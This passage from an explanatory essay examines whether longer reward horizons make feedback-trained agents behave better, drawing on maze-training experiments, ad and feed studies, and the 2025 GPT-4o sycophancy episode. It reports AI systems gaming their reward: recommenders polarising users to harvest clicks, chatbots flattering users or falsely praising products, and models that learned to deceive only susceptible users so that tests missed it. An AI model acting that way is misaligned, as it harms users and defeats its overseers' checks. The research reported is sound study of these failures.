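VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every state because the maze has only 30. In a larger world, an agent has to concentrate on the states it could soon reach. Knox and Stone built a version called aVI-TAMER that does this by repeatedly simulating 40-step paths from the agent's current position.

In the fourth experiment, all agents had γ = 0.99 and each training session lasted up to ten visits to the water or 450 steps. The significance tests imply that all 22 trainers using VI-TAMER in the continuing task got the agent to the water ten times, but only 9 of 19 using aVI-TAMER did. The median agent first reached the water after 70 steps with VI-TAMER and 250 with aVI-TAMER. Another 18 trainers used aVI-TAMER in the episodic task and did about as well as the 19 in the continuing one, so making the task continuing no longer produced a clear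 benefit.

Knox and Stone suspect that the trainers' generosity is again responsible. Every state starts with a value of 0, and because most rewards are positive, each update tends to raise the value of a state near the agent. Familiar cells end up with higher values than distant ones the agent has never evaluated. The agent therefore stays where it is, and the trainer never gets a chance to reward the moves near the water.

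One possible solution is to start with high estimates, so that unfamiliar cells look attractive. In 2013, Knox and Stone ruled this out for complex tasks because the agent would explore so much that it would seem to ignore its trainer. They later said that a milder version, such as starting from the average reward, might work, but they did not test it.

The fifth experiment reused mountain car and the 19 existing reward models, but with a continuing task. The learning method also favoured nearby states. Performance was better than in the episodic version at every γ from 0.3 upwards, and at γ = 0.99 the car needed 153 fewer steps per attempt on average. But the best discount factor was still only 0.7, and performance was especially poor above 0.9.

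The sixth experiment added a pit to the maze, nearer to the start than the water. All agents again had γ = 0.99. The numbers of trainers who got their agent to the water at least ten times, again worked out from the significance tests, were:

| | Episodic task | Continuing task |
|---|---|---|
| VI-TAMER (updates all states) | 0 of 16 | 11 of 15 |
| aVI-TAMER (updates mainly nearby states) | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

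In the episodic task, the agent that was worse at maximising its return did better at reaching the water. Knox and Stone think this was because it was less likely to find the positive circuits. Improving an agent's planning can therefore make its behaviour worse if the return it maximises is a poor guide to what the trainer wants.

### What the experiments mean for Hibbard's claim

In the episodic maze, heavy long-term weighting produced degenerate behaviour, which Hibbard thought it would prevent. The far-sighted agents went in circles to collect approval, while the myopic ones did what their trainers wanted. A higher γ therefore does not always make an agent trained on human reward behave better.

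Myopia worked in the maze because the trainers were looking ahead for the agent. They knew the way to the water and could reward a correct first move at once, although its benefit was 19 moves away. People could not do this for a machine that was much more intelligent than they were, because they often could not tell which of its actions would turn out well. (MONA, a training method discussed later, also gives the job of looking ahead to whoever approves the agent's actions.)

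A key press in the maze also means something different from the happiness in Hibbard's design. The trainer presses the key to tell the agent it made a good move, and doesn't think a hundred presses are better than fifty. A far-sighted agent adds up the presses as if they were valuable in themselves. It is more plausible to add up happiness over time, so this part of the problem applies less to Hibbard's machine than to one that people reward with approval.

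Hibbard's machine also has something closer to a continuing task. A machine tutor, by contrast, might receive reward from a student's approval only while the lessons last. If five good lessons earn 1 each and finish the course, while slow lessons earn 0.4 each for as long as the student stays, a tutor with γ above 0.903 per lesson will keep the student from finishing. Hibbard's machine would still receive reward from the student's satisfaction after the course, so it would have less reason to prolong the lessons.

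The difficulty with nearby states is harder for Hibbard to avoid. No machine could evaluate every possible future for the people it serves. If most of its rewards were positive, it might keep people in a familiar, fairly pleasant way of life because it had never properly evaluated the alternatives. A high γ would not correct this, and in Knox and Stone's experiments the far-sighted agents were the ones that had the problem.

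These experiments were small, though, and their agents simple. The live studies all used versions of one maze, with between 7 and 23 trainers in each condition, and the agent knew the layout in advance. A γ of 0.99 gave it an effective horizon of about 80 seconds, far short of the decades that concerned Hibbard. Knox and Stone warn that different keys, instructions, algorithms or tasks might produce quite different results.

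Human ratings of a chatbot's replies raise the same question about γ on a smaller scale. A language model writes a reply in small pieces of text, each of which can count as one step. If a person rates a 500-step reply once, at the end, a γ of 0.99 would reduce the weight of that rating at the first step to less than 1 per cent. A γ of 1 avoids this, and the return stays finite because the reply ends. Positive circuits are also less of a danger, since a rambling reply still earns only one rating, although that rating may be higher if people prefer long replies. But even with a γ of 1, the return leaves out whatever happens to the person after the reply, because the rating is given when the reply ends.

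## Advertising and feeds that optimise for clicks or for later return

A website's operators can see what people do months after a click, which someone rating a single chatbot reply cannot. Several large companies have measured the effects of the same change after a few weeks and again after months or years, and the two results were sometimes opposite. These cases are the nearest thing to a field test of Hibbard's claim. But the companies mostly measured whether people came back, which may be a poor measure of whether their lives went well.

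### How Google measured ad blindness

Showing more advertisements on a search page usually raises revenue immediately. Users may then learn to ignore them, which engineers call ad blindness. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this learning on Google's search pages.

The usual tool is an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the current version of a page (A) and others a changed version (B). *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) explains why running the test for longer is not enough to measure how users learn to behave differently in response to B. This learned effect is small, and the immediate effect of B shifts with the season and with other updates to the system, often by enough to hide the learning.

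They solved this by showing both groups identical pages at the end of the test. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click must then come from what each group saw earlier. But this gives no answer until the test is over, which can take months, so they added a second group that also sees version B. Its members are drawn afresh each day from a large pool of users who almost always see A. On any given day, one group has seen B for weeks and the other is almost new to it, so comparing them shows the learning as it happens.

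In ten tests of different ad loads and ranking methods, users' tendency to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If α is the eventual change and β the learning rate, the change after d days is

α(1 − e^(−βd))

Suppose a company shows 10 per cent more ads, and users eventually become 12 per cent less likely to click on each one, with β = 1/60 per day. If the price per click stays the same, revenue changes as follows:

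| Days after the change | Change in daily revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 | +10% |
| 14 | +7.3% |
| 85 | about 0 |
| 365 | −3.2% |

The extra ads would look worthwhile in a two-week test. An agent with a γ of 0.99 per day would also choose them, because they lower its return only when γ is above about 0.995, an effective horizon of roughly 190 days. The numbers in this example are invented, but Google's long-term studies typically lasted about three months.

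Google could act on the results without giving a learning agent a long horizon. Hohnhold and colleagues built models that predict the eventual change in clicking from early measurements, and used them to judge new versions of the ad system. The most important predictors were the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. In effect, they subtracted a predicted harm from the immediate reward, as in the first section.

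The models had very little data, since each data point was a study lasting months, and the effects of changes to the page's appearance were much harder to predict. The tests also tracked browser cookies rather than people, so they could measure long-term learning only in browsers that kept their cookies. Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that this bias explained the results, because they saw no obvious reason why ad quality would predict it.

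In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that this benefited both users and the business.

The size of the effect depends on the medium. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, a music-streaming service. For 21 months, nine groups received different amounts of advertising, with more than twice as many ads in the highest group as in the lowest. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to the ads as a month-long test would have suggested. Facebook has kept a small random group of users free of ads since 2013, and *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) uses this group to study how ads affect users.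 In a 2022 survey of more than 53,000 people, users with and without ads valued Facebook about equally. Perhaps people find it easier to scroll past an ad than to sit through one between songs.

### Tests that reversed over time

Facebook's data scientists saw a similar reversal when they sent some users only a few notifications. According to their account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), visits fell at first, but the team kept the experiment running for a year. Usage slowly recovered and ended up higher than it would have been with the normal number of notifications. The team concluded that less disruption had made people more willing to open the app unprompted.

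*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects other examples from a workshop with staff from seven major platforms.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Fewer visits | Higher usage after a year |
| YouTube starts ranking by watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Fewer clicks | More users keep returning |
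| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality rules for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the tests companies use to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. A company that relied only on those tests would probably have made the wrong decision in all four cases, even by its own commercial standards.

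These examples probably exaggerate how often short and long tests disagree, since a reversal makes a better story than agreement. For much of what a feed does, the short-term measure and later return seem to match. Cunningham and colleagues also found strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted clicks, comments and similar reactions keeps people coming back for months or years. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a more chronological feed in 2020, those users spent on average 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over the next three months.

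A high click rate can also be a poor guide to whether a notification was useful. Meta (2022) reported that when Instagram chose recipients for a daily digest by their predicted chance of clicking, many of the messages went to very active users, who would have seen the same posts anyway. It is more useful to measure the difference a notification makes, which requires knowing what the person would have done without it. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a newer system that penalises repetitive notifications, such as several about the same author. It sends significantly fewer notifications a day, and people click on a larger share of them. But a higher click rate is still a short-term result, and dropping the least interesting messages would produce one almost automatically.

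### Putting later return into the reward

A recommender can also learn directly from what happens after a recommendation. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test of this on YouTube. The existing system ranked videos by predicted immediate engagement. The new one estimated a longer-term value by adding the discounted value of the user's next visit to the immediate engagement with a video.

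YouTube recommends several videos at once, and even choosing 3 from 20 gives 1,140 possible sets. The researchers avoided valuing every set separately by estimating the long-term value of each video if someone clicks it, then weighting it by the probability of a click. They also discounted by time rather than by number of visits. A visit at time t₂ has the following weight relative to one at t₁, where c sets the time scale:

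γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

With γ = 0.9 and c equal to one day, a visit three days later has a weight of 0.73, however many other visits happen in between.

In one simulation, the myopic recommender raised engagement by 2.3 per cent compared with random choice, and the best far-sighted version raised it by 4.8 per cent. The far-sighted version also recommended better content, as measured by the simulation's quality score. In a three-week test on YouTube, the far-sighted system produced significantly longer engagement than the myopic one. Both systems used the same network design and inputs, so the longer horizon is a plausible cause of the gain. But three weeks is too short to reveal a reversal like the one Facebook saw after two years.

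Other successes provide less evidence about horizons. Rawat discusses a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning, in which one change raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. The recommender's designers assumed that today's recommendation affects what the user wants tomorrow, but did not test whether accounting for this effect produced the gain.

Engineers can also change what the reward measures. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used surveys that asked people to rate what they had watched or read. Few people answer such surveys, so a second network predicted the missing answers, and the recommender's reward included those predictions. Such predictions can be inaccurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, so they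 accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. A recommender strongly optimised for predicted satisfaction may therefore select many items that the predictor overrates.

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, tried to make people visit a platform more often. They studied 2 million occasional users of the platform, which has billions of users. Only about 2.3 per cent became frequent users within five months, and in a longer study the median time for this change was 14 weeks. Credit assignment is very difficult when the event is so rare and happens so late.

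They therefore looked for surrogates, earlier signs that predict the late outcome. One of the best was the diversity of topics in a person's recent history, measured by its entropy D, which is higher when someone spreads their attention evenly over more topics. They multiplied the ordinary reward for each item by

exp[5(D after the item − D before it)]

Suppose someone has watched five cookery videos and five football videos. A first astronomy video raises the entropy of the topics they have watched by about 0.24, so the system multiplies its reward by about 3.3. It multiplies the reward for another cookery video by 0.98. In live tests, people visited more often and their range of topics kept growing. A second version gave a large bonus when someone soon returned to the homepage and found something worth watching, and it mainly increased visits by occasional users.

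Surrogates remain central to newer work. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses them for new items with no long-term record, and treats them as imperfect indicators that a system should combine with the delayed outcome as it arrives. Some recommenders still optimise only for the current session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), for example, trains one on the discounted reward from each choice to the end of the session.

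Even that horizon causes difficulties, because the training data come from an older recommender. Training the new one requires weighting each record by how much more or less likely the new system is to make the same choices, and these ratios multiply. If it is 1.5 times as likely to make each of ten choices, the record gets a weight of about 58, and a few such records can dominate the training. The researchers therefore tried limiting the number of ratios, which makes learning steadier but corrects less fully for the difference between the two systems.

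### Why long sessions may not please users

All these systems learn from what people do, which may differ from what those people would choose on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, without knowing whether the guest loves crisps or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

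Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to visit, and counts as the person's real preferences. While it is still interested, each item is worth v on average and costs W in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. But with probability p, an item hooks the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one whether or not the reflective side wants to. Once the reflective side has had enough, each further item costs W and gives nothing in return. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items in a session is

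T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

and the expected net value to the user is

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

For v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the model gives these results:

| p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As a platform makes its content harder to put down, sessions lengthen until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the longest sessions always leave the user with a net value of zero. Yet a platform could also reach 20 items per session with p = 0 by raising q to 0.95, and the user would then gain 20, so the platform cannot tell the two cases apart from session length alone. A higher p can also help the user, because gripping content may be worth more. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1,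 the user does best at a p of about 0.68, while sessions are longest at about 0.95.

A small extension of the model, which does not itself cover discounting by the platform, shows what a longer horizon would achieve. Suppose users learn from experience whether their visits are worthwhile. A platform that considers only the current session gains from every increase in p, because the user has already arrived, so it will push p above 0.909 and lose the user afterwards. A platform that also counts later sessions will stop at about 0.909. Users then avoid a net loss but gain almost nothing, because someone who gains 1 from each visit returns as reliably as someone who gains 10.

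Real users are probably less all-or-nothing, and tend to come back more often when they enjoy themselves more. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they treat more frequent visits as a sign of a better experience. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) goes further and trains a recommender to minimise the time between sessions. The recommender therefore scores highly when a person opens the app every hour out of habit.

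In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated how much social media use is unwanted in this way. In a randomised experiment, they paid some people to use social media less for a time and let some set limits on their future use. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests habit, and the limits reduced use substantially, which suggests that people wanted help with self-control. Fitting an economic model to these results, they attributed 31 per cent of social media use to self-control problems. That figure depends on the model, but it suggests that a recommender trained on time spent learns from a large amount of use that people regret.

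A designer might prefer to reward general well-being, as Hibbard did in 2005 by choosing life satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is hard in practice, since even large changes in ranking typically moved measures of well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between those whose feeds favoured "meaningful social interaction" and those whose feeds had gone without the change for six months.

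Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group, and a difference of 0.01 takes about 157,000. These figures apply to comparisons of whole ranking systems, and a single recommendation must have a far smaller effect on someone's life satisfaction. A recommender rewarded only for life satisfaction would therefore have almost nothing to learn from, whatever its γ. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on well-being, since the experiments could miss effects on whole societies, or on small groups such as people with eating disorders who see many diet videos.

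### Gaining by changing the user

A recommender with a long horizon can raise its return by finding what people like, or by making them like what it can easily supply. Suppose a user clicks on half of what a varied feed offers. The recommender could instead show 20 one-sided political posts, of which the user clicks on only 30 per cent, and thereby turn them into someone who clicks on 60 per cent of such posts from then on. Compared with the varied feed, it loses 0.2 clicks per post at first and gains 0.1 per post later. The change pays when

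0.1γ²⁰ > 0.2(1 − γ²⁰)

which requires γ to be above about 0.98. A myopic recommender would never begin, because the first post already costs it clicks. This is the same incentive that Hibbard's machine had to alter people, on a much smaller scale.

In a simulation of a political news feed, Evans and Kasirzadeh found that a learning agent consistently used its early recommendations to polarise users, which made their later clicks easier to win. They call this "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They designed the simulated users to be susceptible to polarisation, so the experiment shows that an agent will find such an opportunity, but not how large the opportunity is with real people.

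The live tests by Wang and colleagues show that a recommender can change users' behaviour over time when its reward favours the change. The researchers describe their surrogates as a way to "nudge the users toward the desired user behavior patterns", and the growing range of topics suggests that this worked. Most people would consider broader interests harmless or even good, but the researchers chose diversity because it predicted more frequent visits. The same procedure could have selected a less attractive habit if that habit had predicted visits better.

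*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposes training a model on past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, then penalising the recommender for changes outside a range its designers consider safe. One candidate for that range is how preferences would have developed without the recommender, similar to the reference point in Armstrong's proposal on reward tampering. In simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged. On a real platform, nobody observes how preferences develop without a recommender, since nearly all the data come from people who have been using one.

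Setting γ to 0 may not remove the incentive to change users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated myopic learners inside an outer process that repeatedly copied the more successful ones. A learner that happened to shift its users in a favourable direction scored better later, so the outer process spread its behaviour even though the learner optimised only immediate reward. Companies run a similar outer process when they keep whichever version of a feed has the best retention after six months. Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to move the learners regularly between groups of users, so that the benefit of changing users would go to a different learner.

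## A chatbot trained on immediate ratings

A chatbot company can train its model on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user gives a reply just after reading it. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on this signal to the training of its main model, and the resulting chatbot flattered people. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A higher γ, the remedy that Hibbard proposed, would have had no effect, although OpenAI's explanation sounds like his warning coming true.

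### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model most people talked to in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates it. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores its replies, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

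The April update combined several changes, including better use of people's feedback and of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people or flattered them excessively. By OpenAI's account, this extended to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

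In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not describe testing the same update without the thumbs data, so those data are a likely but unproven contributor to the failure.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The results of its automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It mostly measured the same immediate approval that the new reward had encouraged, so a model that had learned to please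 people would naturally pass it.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which resembles the language of Hibbard's 2005 essay.

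In May OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that it had cut sycophantic replies by more than half in its own tests. These changes mostly concern how OpenAI checks a finished model. OpenAI doesn't explain in either of its two accounts how it would measure long-term satisfaction, or how much weight it would give that in the reward.

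### Why a higher γ would not have helped

The return ends with the user's rating, as in the earlier example of the 500-step reply, so it excludes anything that happens to the user next week, whatever the value of γ.

Suppose users immediately rate a flattering reply 0.9 and a candid one 0.6. A month later, knowing how things turned out, they would rate the flattering reply 0.2 and the candid one 0.8. If training uses only the immediate ratings, the flattering reply earns 50 per cent more reward. The same advantage would hold over an endless series of such replies at every discount factor γ, because γ scales both returns equally.

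Now add the later rating to the reward with a weight of w. Flattery earns 0.9 + 0.2w and candour earns 0.6 + 0.8w.

| Weight of the later rating (w) | Flattery | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 |

Candour wins once w exceeds 0.5, which means that the later rating must make up more than a third of the total weight.

The discount factor does matter if the chatbot receives the later rating as a separate reward. A rating after 30 days keeps more than half its weight only if γ is above about 0.977 per day, and a rating after a year only if γ is above about 0.998. Hibbard's requirement therefore holds in this case, but only after somebody has arranged to collect the later rating. A designer who has that rating could also attach it to the original reply and choose w, and then γ would again have no effect on which reply the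 chatbot chooses.

All this assumes that flattery keeps earning 0.9. If people grew tired of it and their ratings fell, a chatbot trained to maximize ratings over several weeks could learn to avoid it from immediate ratings alone. A three-week trial from 2026, described below, found no sign that people grow tired of flattery.

### Rating a reply after its consequences

Companies can rarely wait a month for a rating, and few users would give one that late. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences of a chatbot's replies instead. Their method, "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their replies.

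Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. If a chatbot in an online shop falsely claims that a television has the resolution a customer wants, the customer may be delighted until the television arrives. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had one requirement and had to ask about it. The customer's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1. A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, which gave 10,000 comparisons for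 training. In one condition, the model judged each conversation as soon as the conversation ended, and in the other, it first learned the outcome of the purchase.

Training on immediate ratings raised the chatbot's satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true benefit fell to −0.71. Most of them must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Training on ratings given with hindsight produced a satisfaction rating of only 0.41, but a true benefit of 0.18, which is far from the best possible purchase but better than buying nothing.

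The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with help from one of two chatbots, each trained in one of these two ways from a slightly newer model. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
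| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one served its customers much worse. A company that collected only these first ratings would have had little reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The experiment is a limited test of long-term effects, however, because nobody bought a real television and the "hindsight" was a single fact that participants learned within the same session.

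Liang and colleagues also calculated how far hindsight has to reach. They define a person's benefit as a discounted sum with its own γ, which here describes how much the person cares about the future and not how far ahead the chatbot looks. If the rater sees the next N steps, the comparison between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1−γ)

Ordinary training on immediate ratings is the case N = 0. With rewards between 0 and 1, this error falls below 1 after about 21 steps for a person with γ = 0.9 and after about 458 steps for one with γ = 0.99. The more people care about the distant future, the longer a designer has to wait, or simulate, before asking them for a rating.

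### When the simulated future is wrong

A simulator can make mistakes too, but Liang and colleagues argue that they are less harmful than a customer's, because the simulator can predict the outcome without using what the chatbot told the customer. False claims about a product then don't change the prediction, so the chatbot gains nothing by making them. To test how much accuracy matters, the researchers replaced the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training. The true benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 that immediate ratings produced.

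That result is encouraging, but the chatbot may still learn the wrong thing from a mistake it can't influence. Suppose a simulator overestimates how people will later feel about flattery, predicting a rating of 0.7 instead of 0.2. Candour then scores higher only when w is above 3. If the simulator predicts 0.8 or more, flattery scores higher at every w, which looks to the company like evidence that flattery is good for people in the long run.

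Outcomes were also easy to predict in the shop because a table recorded whether each product met the requirement, but no such table exists for a person who asks whether to leave their job or apologise to their sister. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where causes work through many stages over a long time. Hibbard's machine had the same difficulty with its forecasts, but it used them to plan, whereas here they are used to calculate the reward.

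### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) takes a more limited approach, training a model by rewarding each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Chatbots trained on single replies tend to answer a vague request at once, because a complete-looking answer rates better than a question. If someone asks for a program that splits a text into words, the chatbot may make it remove punctuation and common words without asking, and the user then has to correct it.

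For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

task success − penalty for length + engagement

where task success compares the result with what the user wanted, and another language model scores how engaging the conversation was. In the case of the word-splitting program, a judge of single replies preferred the immediate answer. The new reward preferred the reply that asked questions, because the answers led to a correct program later.

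Wu and colleagues tested the method on writing, programming and mathematics. The best-known version of their trained model solved 13 per cent of the programming problems and 16.5 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 11 and 12.5 per cent for the same model instructed to ask more questions. They also trained models on a similar combined reward without look-ahead, and these did worse on the writing task. Looking further ahead therefore helped here, because the end of the conversation contained information about success that the first reply did not.

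In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with a chatbot's help, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. Ratings of the ordinary model declined as the conversations went on. One of its users complained, "The AI just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

The method also makes the model ask questions more often when it should simply answer. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it gave a direct answer to only 72 per cent of the clear ones, compared with 90 per cent for the original.

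The bigger limitation for long-term well-being is that the reward measures nothing after the conversation ends. If a chatbot helps an angry employee write a furious resignation letter in a quick, engaging conversation, it succeeds on every part of this reward, even if the employee regrets the letter the next morning. The engagement score might even favour flattery, since people enjoy talking to someone who agrees with them.

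### People prefer chatbots that agree with them

Researchers had shown before the GPT-4o episode that training on user feedback could go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive these users when that earned better feedback. Even when only a small minority of the users were susceptible, the models could learn to recognise them and behave normally with everyone else, so a test on average users might have missed the problem. The users were artificial and the models are now old, but the experiment showed that the incentive to manipulate users was strong enough to affect what the models learned.

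The evidence about real people has since grown. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 widely used models approve of what a user has done. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases. Their 2025 preprint of the same title dates the tests to between March and August 2025, so the rates may not describe the models people use now.

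Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval felt about 25 per cent more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose chatbot had approved.

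These numbers probably overstate the effect of flattery. The comparison was with a chatbot that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. An apology isn't always due. The researchers had no neutral condition because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. They also measured people's intentions right after a conversation, not their later behavior.

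Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) partly addressed both problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The neutral chatbot presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing.

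After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than those who used the neutral one, and they rated the conversation as more helpful. Most of these ratings stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks, but people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot. A training process that added up every rating over the three weeks, with γ = 1, would still have favored flattery. This is good evidence that the problem with immediate ratings is what they measure and when, since a longer horizon would only have added more of the same ratings.

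People with the sycophantic chatbot were, however, less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They did not spend less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that they were less satisfied partly because they compared other people with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. The participants also became nearly as willing to take personal problems to the chatbot as to the people close to them.

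The drop in satisfaction is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. Three weeks is also a short time in a friendship. Still, a company could reliably detect an effect of this size with about 400 people in each group, far fewer than the thousands needed to detect the much smaller effects of changes to a feed. The signal would be much too weak and too late to reward single replies, but a company could use it to reject a finished model, as OpenAI might have done in April 2025 if it had asked users such questions in its A/B test.

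In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

### Loneliness and dependence

It is less clear whether chatbots make people lonely or dependent. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the kind of chatbot use assigned to participants had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This correlation could arise because heavy use increases loneliness or because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

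Relief and dependence can also occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, and describes a group of users that Liu and colleagues called "satisfied dependents". These people reported less loneliness and more problematic use. In a satisfaction survey, they would rate the chatbot highly, perhaps for years. The review also describes users of the companion chatbot Replika who felt intense loss when the company changed it. If the harm appears only when the service changes or ends, even a hindsight rating after a year may come too early.

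Later ratings also miss harms that people never connect to the chatbot. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologise to a friend may lose the friend, blame the friend for it, and still rate the advice highly a year later.

### What the developers say they aim for

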